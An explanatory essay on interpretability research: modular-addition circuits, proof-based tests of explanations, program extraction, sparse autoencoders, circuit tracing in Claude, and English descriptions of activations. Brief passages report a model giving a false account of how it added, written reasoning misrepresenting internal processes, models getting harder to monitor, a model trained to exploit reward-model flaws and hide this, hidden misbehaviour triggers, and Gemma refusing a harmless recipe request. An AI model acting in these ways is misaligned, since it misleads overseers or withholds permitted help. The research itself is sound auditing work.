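Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π/113. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the position of *a* + *b*. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the final position is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113.

The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k* places instead of one, so *w* = 2π*k*/113. For each circle, the calculation goes like this:

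1. The lists for *a* and *b* contain their coordinates on the circle, cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention step and the hidden units combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. The last weights compare the result with each candidate answer *c*:

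   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the third step is only a weighted sum. The network then adds cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over all its circles to get the score for *c*.

If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113. Each angle is then a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the largest possible value. If *c* is wrong, every cosine is below 1, because 113 is prime and *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) cannot be a multiple of 113.

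### Adding 70 and 60

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 70 is at place 14 × 70 = 980, which leaves 76 after division by 113. That is 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1°. Similarly, 60 is at place 49, or 156.1°. The coordinates are (−0.468, −0.884) and (−0.914, 0.405), and the first identity gives

(−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786,

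which is the cosine of 38.2°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction. The number 17 is at place 12, which is also 38.2°, so its score at this frequency is 1.

But 25 is at place 11, only 3.2° away, and scores 0.998. A single circle therefore puts the right answer ahead by less than 0.002. The other circles separate the two clearly, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles count equally, the scores are:

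| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, with 2.59 each. A candidate's score depends only on how far it is from the right answer, so the right answer leads by 2.41 for every sum. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.

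### Removing parts of the network

As with the chess concepts in AlphaZero, finding cosines in a network does not show that the network uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the effect on its error. This error is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1, and 4.73 when it gives all 113 answers the same probability. The intact network's error is 0.00000024.

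| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas | rises by 3% |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | falls by 70% |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | falls by about 80% |
| Remove the ten patterns (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the last weights read | rises to 5.27 |

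Removing any one of the five frequencies also made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The second and third changes are the most convincing because the network did better with only what the explanation describes, so what they removed was apparently noise.

The account is still approximate. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores, and a simple formula fits only 433 of the 512 hidden units well.

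### Familiar mathematics, unfamiliar method

The network's method uses human concepts such as circles, angles, cosines and clock arithmetic, but nobody adds 70 and 60 by working out cosines on five circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method with a slide rule, on which a person adds two lengths by placing them end to end.

The method is unfamiliar, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow why it works, so it is not nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense. There is no such reason for the choice of frequencies. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained 151 similar networks from different random starting points. Most ended up with three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all the possible ones.

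So training that did not reward human concepts still produced a procedure that people can express in them. This is weak evidence against M2, the premise that successful models often use concepts with no human counterpart. The task is itself mathematical, and repeating waves are a natural tool for anything cyclic. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain more and larger mechanisms, so we can infer little from it about how, for example, a large language model adds.

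Multiplication modulo a prime shows how easily people can miss such an explanation when they try the wrong concept. Networks learn this task too, but their internal numbers seemed to use all frequencies, and researchers took the procedure to be less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they had looked for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to be multiplying by adding exponents.

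### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the procedure, but they had not explained how the hidden units, which can only replace negative numbers with zero, multiply sines and cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks use a different procedure, which they called the pizza. They called the procedure above the clock.

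A pizza network takes the point halfway between *a* and *b* on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway point between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the one between 1 and 5. The point between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 (modulo 12), and all three points lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find out which pair of opposite pizza slices the point is in. Doubling the angle does this, since 3 and 9 both end up at 6. The score for *c* on one circle is

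|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes the method weak when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the halfway point is then the centre, which could belong to any slice.

Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention step always gives *a* and *b* equal weight. When they kept only one of each network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the equal-weight network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The equal-weight network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the standard network got all of them right with three. They concluded that a small change in design can lead a network to learn a different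 algorithm from the same training data.

Yip and colleagues then worked out what the hidden units do in pizza networks. Each unit belongs to one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle by which it shifts its input. Together the units approximate an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) × cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over a full circle. One unit supplies the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and with many units the rectangles add up to nearly the right value. In the main network the error was 3% to 5%.

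They also explained why the pizza networks' complete scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The hidden units carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal raises the right answer's score when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, which partly makes up for the pizza formula's weakness there.

### Attempts at a single account

If small changes in design produced unrelated algorithms, every network would need its own explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one scheme, a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, among the whole numbers from 0 to 90, several leave 3 when divided by 7 and several leave 10 when divided by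 13, but only 10 does both.

In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle. In the sum above, frequency 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25 almost level, and the other frequencies rule out 9 and 25. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network needs few frequencies for this. If it picks *m* of them at random for a modulus *n*, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ, whenever

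*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for *n* = 113, and ten for a modulus a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that networks learn the clock at all. They examined hundreds of networks, including a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that its hidden units received the same kind of halfway points as a pizza network's do. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

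In Nanda and colleagues' account, the circles at the start and the cosine scores at the end have lasted. Other researchers disagree about the middle and have revised that part of the explanation several times, even though the network only does modular addition. In 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gave an account of two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished model, but those networks are simpler than the transformer.

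### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Several of these explanations looked convincing when they came out, so researchers wanted a stricter test than their own judgement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using an explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Trying every input also proves this, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A correct explanation should allow shortcuts, such as treating a large group of inputs as a single case. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives either a long proof or a weak guarantee.

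Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Averages for 151 networks show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95% |
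| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true of the network. Each part differs slightly from its description, and a proof must allow for the worst case, in which all the small errors add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't add up this way.

Yip and colleagues' explanation of the hidden units gives a short proof of an upper bound on the error in the integral, which is 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. The true error is 3% to 5%, so the explanation is informative but misses much of why the approximation is so good.

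The test has also exposed incomplete explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compute the combined effect of two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

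Proof length measures how faithful and compact an explanation is, but not whether a person can follow it. A computer could check a short proof that nobody understands, much as Shapiro's trees classified every chess position correctly but still confused readers. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using this method on larger models is that researchers have so far written the proofs by hand.

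### What one line of code leaves out

A programmer can replace the whole network with

`c = (a + b) % 113`

where `%` gives the remainder. As the redundancy argument predicts, nobody needs this network for adding. But the case doesn't show that an explanation leads to a replacement, because everyone knew the line of code before the training began. The explanation itself would make a worse replacement, since a program that computes cosines on five circles is slower and no more accurate.

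The line of code gives the same outputs as an accurate network but doesn't describe how the network computes them, so it also can't replace the explanation. For instance, it doesn't explain why the network improved so late. Nanda and colleagues used their account to measure how well each earlier version of the network would do with only the five frequencies. They found that the rotation procedure developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

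The explanation also predicts where a network is weak. One of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network has frequency 17. Modulo 59, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other on that circle, and the pizza formula multiplies their scores by only 0.03. The network's other two main circles, with frequencies 3 and 44, multiply the scores for the same pair by 0.53 and 0.34. For a sum such as 3 + 29, the network therefore depends almost entirely on these two circles, so damage to them should cause mistakes on such sums first. Leaving the network with a single circle did reduce its accuracy to zero at certain differences between *a* and *b*.

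So R4 holds for anyone who wants to add numbers, but not for anyone who wants to understand how networks learn. Such an explanation would also matter to people who rely on a network they cannot yet replace.

### Extracting programs from networks

A stronger test of the redundancy argument is to start from the network and get a program out of it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few internal numbers as memory. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

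1. It trains the smallest network it can find that does the task without errors.
2. It simplifies the weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged.
3. It groups the memory's values into clusters and matches each cluster to whole numbers or bits.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that update the memory and give the output, and writes them as Python code.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of each task's inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the two methods together solved 43. The program MIPS extracted from a network that adds binary numbers uses the method children learn at school, with one variable for the digit and another for the carry.

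MIPS did less well on modular addition. It extracted a program for keeping a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, although a network had learned each of these tasks perfectly. In general, it failed when the memory's values were too noisy to sort into clusters, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity.

A rule-based program can also be correct but too hard to read to explain anything. One version of the extracted code for summing the last five numbers in a list updates five variables with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The version MIPS found with the simplification step stores the last five numbers and adds them up, so it does explain the computation.

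By 2026 researchers had extended such methods to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered short, readable programs from small transformers trained on formal tasks. The programs are in RASP, a programming language designed to match how transformers compute. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes Python code that imitates individual attention components of other language models. Replacing some of those components with the code hardly changed the model's behaviour. This tests an explanation directly, but it replaces only parts of a model.

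### Programs written by language models

Many researchers now skip the network and ask a language model to write a readable program from examples. The danger is that the program will only list those examples. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that finds prime factors, turning 12 into [2, 2, 3] and 30 into [2, 3, 5]. A program with one line per example would fit the examples perfectly but fail on 100 because, unlike an endgame table, it would not cover every case.

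The system makes the language model try simple programs first and add conditions and loops only when simpler code fails. It then shows the model which examples the program still gets wrong. With DeepSeek V3.2, it solved 59% of the tasks on average, compared with 32% when the model answered directly. A solution had to work on examples the system had never seen.

Other projects apply the idea to tasks for which people normally train opaque models:

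- Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write classification rules one at a time. The rules matched or beat those of the best rule-learning programs on tables, and beat them by large margins on text.
- Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had a language model write code that measures features of chess positions, images and texts. Decision trees built on those features were often competitive with neural networks.
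- *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) produced Python programs that play Atari video games about as well as trained networks, after much less training.

These results strengthen Rudin's case, because readable programs now compete with opaque models on text, images and games as well as on tables. But like the re-arrest study, they support the redundancy argument only indirectly, since nobody obtained the programs by explaining a network. People also still needed a learned model to find the rules, as they did with Graham's spam filter, and here the model was very large.

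A model designed for machines to interpret may also be hard for people to read. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), for example, agents search for new kinds of model that other AI agents can interpret.

Language models can also do the reverse and write a network's weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network with 20,486 weights that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 on a version of the video game Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training.

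*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls similar networks "programs in network form". In a related set of transformers whose weights were written rather than learned, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. So a neural network need not be unreadable. Much of the difficulty that Burrell described comes from the search that normally sets the weights during training. But written weights do not combine well with training. A single standard training update removed most of one game-playing network's success.

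## Large language models: how much has a description in human terms

Researchers could explain the modular addition network almost completely because it had one task and 512 hidden units. A large language model writes poems, answers medical questions and adds numbers with the same billions of weights, and no rule-based program can do all of these tasks. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. An explanation has to cover what the activations mean and how the model computes later ones from earlier ones.

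### Why a single neuron rarely has a label

The simplest approach is to collect the texts that most activate one neuron (another name for a hidden unit) and look for what they have in common. Often they have nothing in common, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this problem to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

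For example, two neurons can represent three topics. A text about France might set them to (1, 0), a text about cooking to (−0.5, 0.87) and a text about law to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes for all three topics and the second for two, so neither has a simple label. But each topic has its own direction, and a French recipe sets the neurons to the sum of the values for France and cooking, (0.5, 0.87). The scheme fails only when all three topics occur together, because their values then cancel out to (0, 0).

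Superposition therefore works if most concepts are absent from most texts. A sparse autoencoder uses this fact to undo it. It is a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, it computes

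*f* = σ(*Ax* + *a*) and *x̂* = *Bf* + *b*.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* the list of feature strengths, and *x̂* an attempt to rebuild *x* from *f*. The function σ removes negative values and keeps most features at zero, and training fits the numbers in *A*, *B*, *a* and *b*. It minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activations and *S* is a penalty for having many active features. In the example, the autoencoder should turn the two numbers for a French recipe into the three feature strengths (1, 1, 0).

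The features have no names after training, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is active and suggests a label, such as "cooking". The label is a guess about what those texts share, and later texts may show that it is wrong.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their features approximate what the model's neurons compute instead of only rewriting the activations. They fitted 30 million features, then drew a graph for one prompt at a time, showing which features were active and how strongly each affected the others.

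For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

1. Features for the approximate size of the numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
2. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
3. Later features combine the two results into 95.

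The method works without carrying a 1. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, the nearest number ending in 5, so the rough path can be off by almost 5 and the answer will still be correct.

The model has a feature for the pair of endings because a unit that adds up its inputs and switches on above a threshold cannot pick out exactly the pairs with a given sum in one step. Suppose such a unit switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Those two pairs together provide the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must also switch on for at least one of these, although neither adds up to 5. The model instead uses an intermediate feature for each kind of pair, much like the entries in the addition table that children memorise.

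To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of selected features in the real model. Reversing "ends in 6" left the rough path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding two numbers that end in 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the sum of two numbers that end in 6 should end in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments are good evidence for two separate paths but weaker evidence for the details of each.

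Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same addition features as before, so the description was intelligible but false. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text and learns to add through a different process, so nothing ensures that the two agree. A program written from the false explanation would be simple and exact, and better than one that copied the model's own method. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the reasoning a model writes out before an answer often misrepresents its internal process. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems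 without visible reasoning.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. The model predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36, where 1959 is the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. People have no word for a category that covers both sums and journal citations, so this is the kind of machine concept that premise M2 predicts. But a short English phrase describes it well, so it does not make the explanation unintelligible.

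### A satisfying account for a quarter of the prompts

On some prompts, the model's steps were close to those a person would take. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path.

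Lindsey and colleagues chose such examples because the method had worked on them. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they understood only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and nobody else checked.

The features also only approximate the model. For Haiku, the largest set rebuilt the neurons' output with an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5% with 88 active features. When Ameisen and colleagues ran this smaller model with features in place of its neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on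 ordinary text should be better.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction to the substitute model for whatever its features miss, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match and nobody can interpret them, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. A better test is to change a feature and compare the effects in the two models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

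The graphs are also too big to read, since a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes about nine-tenths of the features. This loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained and often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes. According to Lindsey and colleagues, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and the diagrams are intelligible because they leave most of it out.

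### Whether features are concepts

One of the features in a box labelled "Texas" responded to text about law and government in Texas, which is a narrower concept than the label suggests and hardly relevant to the question. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their idea of what counts as a feature is still fuzzy.

If features were the model's own basic concepts, a larger autoencoder should find the same features as a smaller one, plus any the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured how the error changed. A fall in error meant that the feature added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, and a rise meant that it duplicated something already there. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller autoencoders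 were incomplete.

Existing features also changed as the autoencoders grew. Earlier researchers had seen one feature split into several, for instance when a feature for a way of encoding data as text became separate features for its letters, its digits and one kind of content. Leask and colleagues found that features can also merge. This happens because training penalises active features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If each active feature adds 0.1 to the penalty, the blue square's penalty is 0.2 in the first autoencoder and 0.1 in the second. Both rebuild the activations equally well, so training will favour the combined features, even if the network represents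 colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to break such combinations into parts. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes. Features can still be meaningful, since "blue", "square" and "blue square" are all human concepts. But the researcher's settings partly determine which features are found, so a list of them is not a neutral inventory of the concepts in a network.

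Even an autoencoder of the best size fails to separate some concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if an autoencoder were trained only on texts in which thunder and lightning occur together, nothing in its training would favor giving them separate features.

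Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results on practical tasks. One is steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept, for example by increasing the strength of a feature. In its survey of results, *Position* (2025) reports that prompting and further training both steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. On another task, four simpler methods, including logistic regression, outperformed sparse autoencoders.

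*Position* argues that these tasks are the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. Someone who already knows which concept she wants can collect examples and train a simple method to recognise it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable, and it explains why Anthropic's researchers could discover the unusual addition method without first guessing it.

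*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor results more directly. It concedes that the early optimism has faded, but reports that features can steer a model about as well as a standard form of further training if researchers label them with a different method. That would mean the poor results came largely from the labels rather than the features. It also makes the labels look less reliable, because a feature that seems useless under one label may work well under another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions two uses for which sparse autoencoders seemed to be the best method available: interpreting models of human preferences and preventing unwanted behaviour in a model's output.

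### Describing activations in ordinary English

Someone still has to interpret a list of features, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves". The method it introduces produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

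1. The researchers take the activations at one token from the model they are studying.
2. A copy of the model turns them into a description in English, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the error smaller.

They measure success by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean),

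which is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, the descriptions scored between 0.6 and 0.8. However, the two copies had already learned from summaries of the text up to the token in question, and this preparation alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. So perhaps half of the final score reflects what the text was about, not what the model had worked out from it.

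This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions contain many false claims, and further training did not make these rarer. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction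 more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether any single claim was true.

Researchers can check a description's claims about a text by reading the text, but a claim that the model suspects a test needs other evidence, such as the results of an intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the old and new descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The description had therefore captured something that affected the output, though not precisely enough to control it.

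The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check independently, which is more convincing than a description that only sounds right. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first plausible hint of it in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated from other languages while their answers had not, and they found such data.

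Robbins compared explanations of opaque models to translations from a language nobody can read. Rebuilding the activations from their descriptions partly addresses this concern, because a translation unrelated to the original could not be turned back into it. But the translator is itself an opaque language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that it might infer plausible things that the activations do not contain. They also suggest that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

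They also tested the method on finding something unknown, the kind of task for which *Position* recommends sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the English descriptions could find the cause even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the relevant documents, so the autoencoder's training data may matter as much as the method.

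### New words for machine concepts

People could give a machine concept its own word instead of describing it at length in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose this partly to keep researchers from seeing human concepts where there are none. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume it tracks sentiment as people understand it. A new word reminds them that they still have to find out what the neuron tracks. A good new word has to be general enough to use often, specific enough to be informative, and close enough to what people already know for them to learn it. Others prefer to have the machine learn to translate into an agreed vocabulary, an approach Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) discuss in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

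Hewitt and colleagues tested their idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added one new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word, so prompts without the word give exactly the same output as before. The training data were prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

Their first word stood for keeping to a requested length. They asked for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, and none of the ordinary model's answers to their test prompts had the requested length. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word in the same request, many more answers had the right length.

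The second word stood for diversity. A stronger model wrote several different answers to each prompt as training examples, and each new answer was preferred to the previous one. The test was to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within ten attempts with a probability of 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. Guessing only those two numbers would succeed at most 2/9 of the time, or 22%. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

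In these experiments, people taught the model human concepts, length and diversity. Only the third experiment tried to get a concept from the model. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the best and worst of them to capture what Gemma rates as good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model gave an effusive one. Asked for the opposite, it refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

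The difference in scores is small, and ordinary words like "effusive" and "refusal" describe much of what the researchers found. So the experiments show that people can control a model with a new word, but they do not produce a concept from the machine-only part of Kim's picture. The grandmasters' chess lessons come closer, although nobody named the concepts in them.

### Will larger models think in our concepts?

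New words would be less necessary if models came to share human concepts as they got larger. This could happen in language models for a reason that did not apply to AlphaZero. They learn from text people wrote, and the categories people use help predict what they write next.

Some evidence suggests that parts of a language model can be described in human terms. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Leask and colleagues also cite studies in which simple probes could extract places and dates from a language model's activations, and in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello represented the state of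 the board.

These results make it hard to argue that networks use only categories that people lack. But a model that represents "small" the same way in French and English, or even in every language, could still apply the concept differently from people in unusual cases. The feature comparison also covers only two models, which is too few to establish a trend.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, in ways that no human concept explains. They also expect models that surpass people to move further from human concepts. AlphaZero is some evidence for this, since its match with Stockfish's measure of threats first rose and then fell as it got stronger. In the addition study, Claude could describe the school method, which it had presumably learned from its training text, but it added in another way. Learning from people's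 descriptions of a task apparently does not ensure that a model does the task as people do.

### Do we already have enough words?

The other objection is that people can describe any machine concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept this but think the descriptions would be too long to use. The English descriptions of activations support both points. They capture a good deal without new vocabulary, but each one can take about 500 tokens and covers the activations at a single token and layer. Describing a text of 10,000 tokens would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to go much beyond that length.

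Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that a complete map of a model's parts would help. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but the map alone did not give them a meaningful understanding of how it works. The huge graphs from Claude suggest the same problem.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that people can take in only so much information before an explanation stops helping, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out more. If this is right, new words would help by fitting more into each sentence, but people can learn only so many.

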